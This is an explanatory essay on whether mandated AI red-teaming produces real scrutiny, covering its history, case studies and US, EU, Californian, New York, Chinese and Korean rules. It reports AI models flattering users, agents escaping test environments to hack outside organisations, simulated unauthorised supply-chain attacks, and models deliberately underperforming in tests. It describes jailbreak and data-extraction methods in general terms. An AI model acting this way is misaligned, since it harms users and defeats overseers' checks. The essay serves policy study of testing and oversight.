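# Red-Teaming Mandates in AI Governance: Does Required Adversarial Testing Create Meaningful Scrutiny?

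## What AI red-teaming is, and when a required test counts as scrutiny

AI red-teaming means probing an AI system as an adversary would, to find flaws and harmful behaviour. The red team, which can be made up of people or programs, may try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, trick it into leaking private data or get it to write hate speech. It records what worked so that the developer can fix the flaws. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, took up the practice voluntarily. Since 2023 governments have begun to write it into law.

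The EU's AI Act uses the term "adversarial testing" for much the same activity as red-teaming. A legislature can require a developer to run the tests, record them, report the results to an agency, publish them, or let outsiders check them. People hope any of these duties will produce scrutiny, meaning testing that could have found the failures that matter, with results that reach someone competent and independent and can change what the developer does. Critics think much current practice falls short of that and call it security theatre, a visible safety measure that reassures people without reducing risk much.

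### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) instead traces the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed opponent in American Cold War simulations. It also mentions a much older, related role, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

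The idea reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems and report the weaknesses. In the 1990s, specialists known as "tiger teams" did similar work for hire. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice spread through the US government and broadened beyond computer security. The Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. Majumdar and colleagues regret that AI developers adopted the practice of attacking systems but mostly dropped this questioning of assumptions. They think a red team should start work before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and that a team that only attacks a finished model starts too late.

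When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming". Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, tried to get the leading language models to produce harmful output. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) presented the event as showing what external testers could do, and the organisers promised to give the data to the companies behind the models.

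The move to language models changed what counts as a successful attack and how flaws can be repaired. A security team that reaches the payroll database has plainly succeeded, but an AI red team often tries to make the model produce a sentence it should not, and somebody has to decide which sentences those are. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. The developer can make an attack harder or block one version of it, but the next red team may well find another.

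### Benchmarks, penetration tests and other neighbours

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one model with another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards) contains a typical example. A second language model grades the system's answers in a set of test conversations as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI compares the score with that of an earlier model. Red-teamers are not limited to fixed tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their advantage is that they can tailor their attacks to the particular system and search for its worst behaviour.

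Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and safeguards can interfere with that measurement. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore gives models access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters during these evaluations, according to its *Incident Report*. One of its tasks is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A red team testing the safeguards leaves the filters on and tries to get past them. The same staff in the same laboratory often do both kinds of testing, but a model can do badly on one and well on the other.

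In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a computer system and list the ways in. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, distinguish this from security red-teaming, which starts from a model of the adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary would see. In a bug bounty, the company appoints no team and instead makes a standing offer to pay any outsider who reports a flaw.

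An audit checks whether a company follows its stated safety practices, and the auditor may never interact with the model. Feffer and colleagues cite two security researchers, Wood and Duggan, who warned in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who mistake it for one will share less about their weaknesses. This is awkward for lawmakers, because if a finding can become evidence against the developer, its staff have a reason to look less hard or write less down.

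None of these boundaries is firm. Developers increasingly automate red-teaming with programs that send prompts to a model in bulk, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes how this blurs the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. The meaning of the term also varies between employers. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while a risk-management specialist thought of red-teaming as content moderation done in advance. A statute that requires red-teaming without defining it would let each of them continue their current practice.

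### One exercise, from instructions to fix

In May 2026, four experts at the AI Security Institute tried to get instructions for producing anthrax from a commercial chatbot, according to the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and the chatbot refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that the companies try to fix the fault and report back. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

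How much a team finds depends a good deal on what the developer gives it. In 2025, for an earlier round of work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, variants of its models with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor for danger. It also switched off individual defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that government researchers found a range of previously unknown vulnerabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST, the US standards agency, says the work led to concrete security improvements at both companies.

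Developers do not always make repairs so readily. Feffer and colleagues describe how academics found a prompt that made ChatGPT recite parts of its training data, including private information. The academics notified OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI acted only after the paper came out, when it changed the product to make the attack less likely to work and forbade the attack in its terms of use. Feffer and colleagues still count this as a rare success, because most of the published attacks they looked at had led to no visible repair.

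### Who does the testing, and for whom

Developers do most AI red-teaming. The big companies employ their own red teams and bring in outsiders as needed. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, mainly in cybersecurity and the policing of online platforms. Outside evaluators include specialist firms, university groups and crowdworkers paid by the hour. Sometimes the public takes part. NIST's AI testing group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran a contest with the company Gray Swan in which participants competed to develop new attacks on AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the format.

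Government institutes fall between the companies and the state. The AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, while its American counterpart has about $10 million this year. It has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their models. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* shows that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary.

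Regulators write and enforce the rules but seldom test anything themselves. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gave a practical reason for their interest in red-teaming as of 2024. Officials cannot easily set a numerical safety standard for a system that writes new text in answer to any question, but they can list the outcomes they fear and have independent testers look for them. This approach is sensible, though it shifts much of the standard-setting to the testers, who decide how hard to look and when to stop.

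### Five conditions

For a mandate to make AI systems safer, a chain of events has to run from the statute book to the world outside:

1. Developers carry out testing that they would not have done otherwise.
2. The tests are capable of finding the failures that matter.
3. The results reach someone who is able to judge them and free to do so.
4. Someone acts on them.
5. Less harm follows.

A law can achieve the first step and fail at any of the others. Even that step is less certain than it looks, because companies would do much of the testing anyway. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of staff at laboratories pursuing human-level AI, in which 98% agreed that such laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Customers also give companies a reason to test, since a business that buys a chatbot does not want it to invent refund policies. Counting all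 the tests that companies run after a law takes effect will therefore overstate the law's effect. The law's contribution is the tests that developers would otherwise have skipped, or that cover risks nobody had a commercial reason to examine.

Whether a test can find what matters depends on the testers' skill, time, instructions and access. A team that finds nothing may simply have lacked these, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions against treating an empty result as evidence of low risk. Judging a finding takes expertise, enough detail to work with, and enough independence that the judge won't lose a job or contract over an unwelcome verdict. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to act on findings by tracking each issue, ranking it by risk, fixing it and verifying that the fix has not created new problems. Without these steps, they write, red-teaming is "merely a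 performative exercise". Harm falls only if the fix keeps working among real users and those who wanted the dangerous output cannot get it as easily from another model.

The chain broke at a different point in each of three cases. In the first, invited testers in an autumn 2024 red-teaming exercise wrote up the vulnerabilities they found and the exploits they used. One of them reports in *unofficial publication* (2025), a brief post on a Williams College website, that the write-up was never published. The tester gives the date, January 2025, the month the US administration changed, and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. An outsider cannot tell whether the companies concerned received the findings privately, in which case the exercise may still have done some good, or whether the testers' skilled work was wasted.

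A test can still count as scrutiny when its results are confidential. The AI Security Institute keeps much of its research private but shares it with certain government agencies and companies, so competent people see it and engineers can act on it. It also publishes some unflattering results about named products. In September 2026, for example, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. When a result stays confidential, however, the public can't check whether anyone acted on it.

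Anthropic's early testing of its Claude model had the opposite problem. The company hired several hundred crowdworkers without special training to make the AI behave badly, and later released all 38,961 of their attacks. Few exercises have been so open, and other developers could use the data to test their own models. But tasks in crowdsourced exercises of this kind took about 30 to 50 minutes, and some workers kept returning to the same sort of harm because it was easy to provoke. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risks that are harder to attack may have gone completely untested. Releasing the attacks did little to expose dangers that an untrained person cannot find in that time.

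The last case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had experienced staff try out in April 2025. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI launched it. Within days the company found that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and it began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the launch was "the wrong call". The staff checks were informal, the company lists them separately from red-teaming, and no tester had named flattery as the problem, so this was less serious than overruling a formal warning. Still, the warning reached people with the authority to stop the launch, and they gave more weight to the user figures, so a duty to test would have made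 no difference. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when the numbers are good, though no law required it to make that promise.

### The security-theatre charge

The best-known criticism of red-teaming as a policy tool appeared in January 2024, three months after a US executive order made the term official. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six publicly documented exercises to see whether the practice was defined clearly enough to base rules on: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON event. The exercises differed on almost every point that a regulator would need to specify.

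| Point of difference | What the six exercises showed |
|---|---|
| Purpose | From a defined national-security risk to "harmful" behaviour of any kind |
| Object tested | Sometimes the model with its safeguards, sometimes a version without them |
| Testers | Chosen specialists, crowdworkers or conference visitors, or other language models |
| Time | Six to seven months before release in two cases; about 30 to 50 minutes a task for crowds |
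| Disclosure | Specific examples of harmful output in half the cases; the full set of attacks in one |
| Consequences | Proposed or actual repairs, often without details; no decision to withhold a model |

Feffer and colleagues' survey of 104 research papers found a similar spread of methods. Of these papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept in any context, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues think this focus on disputed harms is a misuse of effort, since it can also train models to refuse harmless requests. But they acknowledge in a footnote that researchers ask a chatbot how to build a bomb largely because a successful answer proves that the safeguard is brittle, whatever the researchers think of the answer itself.

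They also read the public comments NIST had gathered on carrying out the order. Firms with years of testing experience asked for clearer guidance. Google complained that people used "red-teaming" as a "catch-all" for all kinds of safety testing. Companies and civil society groups disagreed about external testing. Google wanted it only where "necessary and technologically feasible", without explaining how to assess feasibility. Mozilla and others pressed for independent testers.

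Feffer and colleagues conclude that using red-teaming as a blanket answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater". They fear that a company will announce that it has red-teamed its model, and nobody will learn what the team looked for, what it found or what changed. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) are more critical in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that no finite set of tests can cover a general-purpose model, and that red-teaming has done more to make companies' safety claims acceptable than to establish that they are true.

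The evidence for the charge is limited. The six exercises were found through news stories and company reports, so they are not a representative sample of the industry, and the Carnegie Mellon group grants that firms may test well in private. All six also date from 2023 or earlier. The group's most striking finding, that no exercise led a developer to withhold a model, would now need a qualification, because in April 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. But that was the company's own choice, and it hardly shows that red-team findings regularly stop releases.

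More important for lawmakers, Feffer and colleagues call red-teaming necessary, though perhaps insufficient, and ask for more guidance and requirements from above. In all six cases the testers exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed. The paper lists questions for a red team to settle before it starts, while it works and when it reports, including which risk it is probing, whether its resources match a real adversary's and who is responsible for fixing the flaws it finds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a later paper co-written by three of the five (Feffer, Sinha and Heidari), recommends that AI testers adopt practices from computer security, including agreed rules of engagement and a formal procedure for disclosing flaws. The theatre charge is best read as an objection to vague mandates, not to precise ones.

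### Whose values, and whose work

A precise mandate would still have to settle which failures matter, and to whom. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research address this question in a December 2024 essay, drawing on the history of social media. Platforms at first let their own engineers decide what to remove, and those engineers underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced because they seldom experienced it themselves. The researchers argue that AI companies are repeating this pattern. The companies openly say that their models will produce harmful content, but they say much less about how they decide what counts as harmful.

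The essay offers argument and analogy, with no new data on red teams, but its observations about labour bear on whether testers are free to judge. Employees may be unable to refuse an assignment, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from speaking about the result. Outside experts often receive model credits or job prospects instead of a fee. Companies pass some of the work to contractors overseas, where workers have less protection and it is harder to trace who did what.

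Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it. They may have to imagine themselves as a trafficker or a terrorist, write what such a person would write, and read the model's reply. Gillespie and colleagues expect red-teamers to suffer some of the same trauma as content moderators, along with moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own ethical code. Testers who are exhausted, or who avoid the worst subjects, will also miss things. Mandates will increase the demand for this work, and the usual safeguards are weak. The organisers of the DEF CON event had therapists on call and took it as a good sign that nobody used them, but Gillespie and colleagues reply that people who need help often do not ask for it.

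## The duty to test and the duty to report

Lawmakers have left most of these choices to developers. Several of the laws that people call red-teaming mandates require a company to hand over results, keep a file or publish a summary, but not to red-team. A company can often comply without running any test it had not already planned.

### The American order of 2023

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The definition includes discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse, so it covers nearly everything developers call red-teaming. The clause that bound developers was much narrower. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, and it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations,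 or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Developers of such models had to give the government their results from "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". Until NIST wrote that guidance, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They also had to describe what they had done to make the models safer.

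This was a duty to report, so a developer that had never tested for biological risks could truthfully have answered that it had no results. The order told NIST only to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to red-team, and it set no penalty for leaving a danger unexamined. The permanent version of the clause did refer to NIST guidance, which arguably implied that tests would exist, and a report with no results from a leading laboratory would certainly have looked odd.

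On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting routine in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would notify the department of any training run above the threshold, including runs it planned for the next six months. Officials would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, and seven more days to clarify an answer if asked.

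The questions had to cover red-team results and the company's response to them, but officials could also ask about other matters. An official who noticed that a company had sent no biological results could have asked why, and a company that expected the question might have run the test. A reporting duty can therefore produce some testing, if the officials who read the reports know what is missing.

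The reporting burden was small. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The public would have learned nothing directly, because the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence.

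The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. A later order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old one. The order Trump signed in June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. On the public record, the federal government used its power to demand red-team results once, in the 2024 survey, and the answers remain secret.

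### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act does require testing. Its central provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, obliges providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. A provider that releases such a model without testing it has broken the law even if nothing goes wrong.

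The Act does not define adversarial testing. Recital 114, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, says that providers should test models, in particular before first placing them on the market, through "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A company may therefore do all the testing with its own staff.

Annex XI requires the provider to keep a file containing the evaluation strategies and results, the criteria and metrics, and, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The qualifier "where applicable" fits poorly with Article 55, which requires adversarial testing for all these models. The provider must hand over the file when the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, asks for it. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish the test results.

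The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55. Providers that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

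Under that chapter, signatories must evaluate each model with methods that are at least state of the art. The chapter lists red-teaming as a suitable method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a human with a dangerous task. It also sets a standard for elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do during testing. Testers must match the skill and resources of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. In many cases, signatories must also bring in outside evaluators.

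The Code also requires signatories to send in a file, not just keep one. A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report sets out the risks the company considered, its evaluation results, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for going ahead. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials see more than the company's own selection. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim report and follow with the full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

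### Enforcement and the research exemption

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

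A regulation that took effect on 10 August strengthens the Commission's power to evaluate models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure it runs on. It may also demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. Providers must not impose restrictions that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can make them switch off logging that would reveal what its testers are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The American order contained no comparable powers.

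The first use of these powers has been modest. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

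On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they might be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is uncertain whether the law covers these events, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised when it broke the story. The Act's scope clause, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows with the July 2026 amendments, covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". In OpenAI's case, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development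 before a model reaches the market or enters service. Both breaches happened during tests, and several lawyers concluded that the Act does not apply.

Others read the exemption more narrowly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways in which the scope clause could extend to models that a company uses only in-house. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation that published the memorandum, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any internal or external deployment, so the exemption would end once a developer's own staff start using the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies against assuming that a model they never release falls outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

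Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into a real company's servers is hard to describe that way.

A strict reading of the exemption also conflicts with the testing duty, because the Act calls for testing mainly before release but excludes such testing from its scope. The most natural solution is to treat the duty as enforceable only once a model is released. A provider that places a model on the market must then be able to show that it tested the model beforehand, while a model that is never released creates no duty. The Commission could then examine the testing behind ChatGPT, but not the testing of a powerful model that a company reserves for its own researchers. Apollo Research's reading would close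 much of that gap, though perhaps not for a model that escapes during its first evaluation, before anyone has deployed it.

The duty to report serious incidents has similar problems in borderline cases. OpenAI told the AI Office about its July breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems. The office knew of that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

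### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use, what they do when a model crosses one, and how they use outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

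SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but it does not require red-teaming unless the company has committed to it there. A company that promises to red-team every new model for biological risks, for example, must do so. The law is therefore better at stopping companies from quietly dropping their existing practices than at getting them to adopt new ones. A company can lower its own standard by revising the framework, though it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

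A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Public safety is a reasonable ground for withholding a working attack prompt, but trade secrecy is a broader ground that a company could use to withhold the details of its test methods.

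California also deals explicitly with models that never reach the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This addresses some of what remains disputed in Europe, but the state receives only summaries, and only of assessments the company has chosen to make. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that clause before the final vote. Illinois has since passed an audit law.

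New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with duties modelled on California's. Large developers must publish and follow a framework. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

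| Law | Test | Document | Report to government | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and proposed rule (revoked 2025) | No duty | No separate duty | Results of red-teaming, under a quarterly routine | No duty |
| EU AI Act | Adversarial testing | Test methods and results | The file on request; serious incidents; a Model Report from Code signatories | Summaries from Code signatories, where necessary |
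| California's SB 53 | What the company's framework promises | Unredacted text for five years | Summaries on internal use; incidents within 15 days | Framework; summary of results at release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | What the company's framework promises | Modelled on California's | Incidents within 72 hours | Framework, on California's model |

### China and South Korea

China has gone furthest in specifying the test itself. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could shape opinion. Under a February 2024 technical standard that regulators have relied on in approving services, the developer must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, many of them political. Each test draws at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second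 set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. The test is closer to a benchmark than to red-teaming because its questions and pass mark are fixed, and a model can pass without anyone having tried to get around its safeguards.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems above a computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and to submit the results to the science ministry. The Act leaves the method open. Red-teaming would be an obvious way to comply, but the relevant article does not mention it.

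### One finding under four laws

Suppose a Californian company with several billion dollars in revenue finishes training a model in autumn 2026, using 2 × 10^26 operations. On 11 January 2027 its red team finds a prompt that, in 40 of 100 attempts, gets the model to give detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Engineers add a filter, the rate falls to 2 in 100, and the company releases the model in Europe and the United States on 1 March.

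If the Commerce Department's rule had survived, the company would have reported the training run on 15 January. If officials had sent their questions on 20 January, the company would have had to answer by 19 February, giving the two success rates and describing the filter. The government, but not the public, would have known about the weakness before the launch.

In Europe, a company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office its Model Report by 1 March, or by 22 March if it sends an interim version first. The report must cover the biological evaluation, the filter and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A company that has not signed keeps equivalent material on file, and the AI Office might never ask for it.

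California requires a public summary by 1 March, and New York's amended act follows the same model. The company may leave out the prompt on grounds of public safety. Since the law requires only summaries of the assessment and its results, the company might well comply by reporting in one sentence that tests found a biological misuse risk and that new safeguards had reduced it, without giving the success rate before or after. Readers could not tell whether the rate had fallen from 40% to 2% or only to 30%.

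None of these laws makes the company wait for permission. The launch becomes unlawful in California only if the company promised something stricter in its framework, such as no release while any biological attack succeeds more than once in 100 attempts. The Commission could intervene after the release, or before it in an emergency.

The differences grow if the red team never tests for biological risks. Under the American order, the company would have had no biological results to report. In California, the omission matters only if the company promised such a test in its framework. In Europe, the company has probably broken the law, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing aimed at systemic risks, and the Code lists biological weapons among the risks that every signatory must assess.

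Suppose someone gets past the filter after the launch and uses the model's help to make a pathogen that kills three people. The Code gives a signatory ten days to send the AI Office an initial report of a death. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a user's misuse of a model counts only if a catastrophic risk has come about, and the threshold for that is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Three deaths would probably fall short. New York's deadline is 72 hours, but its amended act largely borrows California's definitions, so that period might never begin.

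### Whether "adversarial testing" is too vague to enforce

A company accused of testing too little in Europe can respond that the Act sets no number of attempts, minimum time or skill level for testers. The Act refers to protocols "reflecting the state of the art", which the leading companies largely determine. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions over which it has little power, because providers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The law also doesn't require providers to disclose that these were choices. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who warned of security theatre made a similar complaint about red-teaming in general.

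The usual reply is that any method a legislature fixed would soon be out of date. Even simple technical figures date quickly. The American order of October 2023 counted a computing cluster as reportable if its machines were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and eleven months later the Commerce Department proposed raising the figure to 300. Attack methods change faster than network hardware, and they change in response to defences. China's question sets illustrate another drawback of precise requirements. An inspector can easily check whether a model reached 90%, but a developer can train the model until it does, and the score is little evidence of how the model would handle an attack that isn't on the list. To limit this problem, the Chinese standard recommends that developers update their questions every month.

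The reply is right about methods, but a rule can leave the choice of attacks open and still require the company to record which risks it tested, who did the testing, how long they had, and why they stopped. Martino Lena proposes a similar approach, a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without prescribing them. The Code already moves in this direction by tying the testers' effort to the resources of a realistic attacker. What counts as realistic is open to argument, but a company would struggle to defend giving two employees an afternoon to imitate a well-funded criminal group.

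The Commission does not need a precise definition of adversarial testing to act against a provider that ran no tests, kept no record of them or gave false information about them. It is harder to judge whether testing was adequate, but the Commission can help settle that by running its own evaluations. If its testers broke a safeguard in a day that the company had certified as sound after a month, the company would have to explain the difference. For this, the Commission needs testers as good as the company's. By early December 2026, it had gone no further than written questions with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had issued no decision showing providers how much testing is enough.

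## What a red-teaming report must contain to be checkable

Officials and outside researchers can judge a red-teaming result only if they know how the testers obtained it. Suppose a company announces that its red team got past a model's safeguards in 2% of attempts. The testers may have been experienced attackers who worked for a month, or junior staff who spent an afternoon on routine prompts. A low rate after a month of expert attacks would be much better evidence of safety. A reader needs nine pieces of information to tell the difference.

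### Nine things a reader needs to know

The threat model describes the aims, skills and resources of the attacker the testers imitated. Filters that stop a curious teenager may not stop a criminal group that sends thousands of automated prompts. If the company doesn't describe the attacker, a reader may take the 2% success rate as the criminal group's when it is the teenager's.

The report should also identify the exact model version and the safeguards in force. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products built on the same model. Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and computer security, so a rate measured on Fable could make Mythos look far safer than it is. Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) ten weeks after that card.

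In a 2025 blog post, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that red teams should attack a model both with and without its guardrails. If attacks succeed in 3% of attempts on the unguarded model, a 2% success rate on the guarded one is little evidence that the guardrails work well. The low rate without guardrails may mean that the attacks were weak or that the model could give little dangerous help.

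The report should state the testers' skill, access, time and budget. Testers need enough skill to carry out an attack and recognise whether it worked. Someone without training in chemistry may mistake a useless recipe for a dangerous one, or overlook a correct one. A tester who can see when a filter has blocked a request, and can try another wording, learns faster than one who sees only a refusal. Time and budget matter because a 2% success rate after half an hour means something quite different from 2% after two weeks.

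The instructions determine what the testers look for. A team told to provoke hate speech will probably not discover that the model helps people write computer viruses, and a reader who sees only the 2% figure will not know that nobody tested for this.

The scoring rule sets out what counts as a success and who decides. If only a complete, working recipe counts, a model that reveals nine of ten steps can still have a perfect record. The reader also needs to know the number of attempts and whether the success rate is a percentage of attempts or of goals. A team that pursues 50 goals, tries each one 100 times and succeeds once overall has reached 2% of its goals but succeeded in 0.02% of its attempts.

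For each repair, the developer should give the failure rate before and after. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new filter. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the filter blocked "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak (a technique for getting round safeguards) that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers one known technique, so red-teamers have to attack the repaired system again to find out how often variants get through. Without the failure rate from before, readers can't tell how much the repair achieved.

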